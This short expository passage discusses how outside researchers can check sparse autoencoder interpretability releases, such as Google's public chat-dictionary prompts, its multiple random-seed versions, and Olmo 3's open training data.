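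Google has made some checks possible. The prompts for the chat dictionaries are public, so outsiders can generate similar conversations and approximately repeat that stage. For some settings, Google also released several versions of a dictionary that differ only in their random starting point. SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's main weaknesses. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in one version can check whether the others have it.

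Olmo 3 would allow a complete check because Ai2 publishes the model's training text. A group could train a suite on that text and release everything needed to repeat the work. So far Neuronpedia lists only one release for each of Olmo 3's two sizes, both by individuals.
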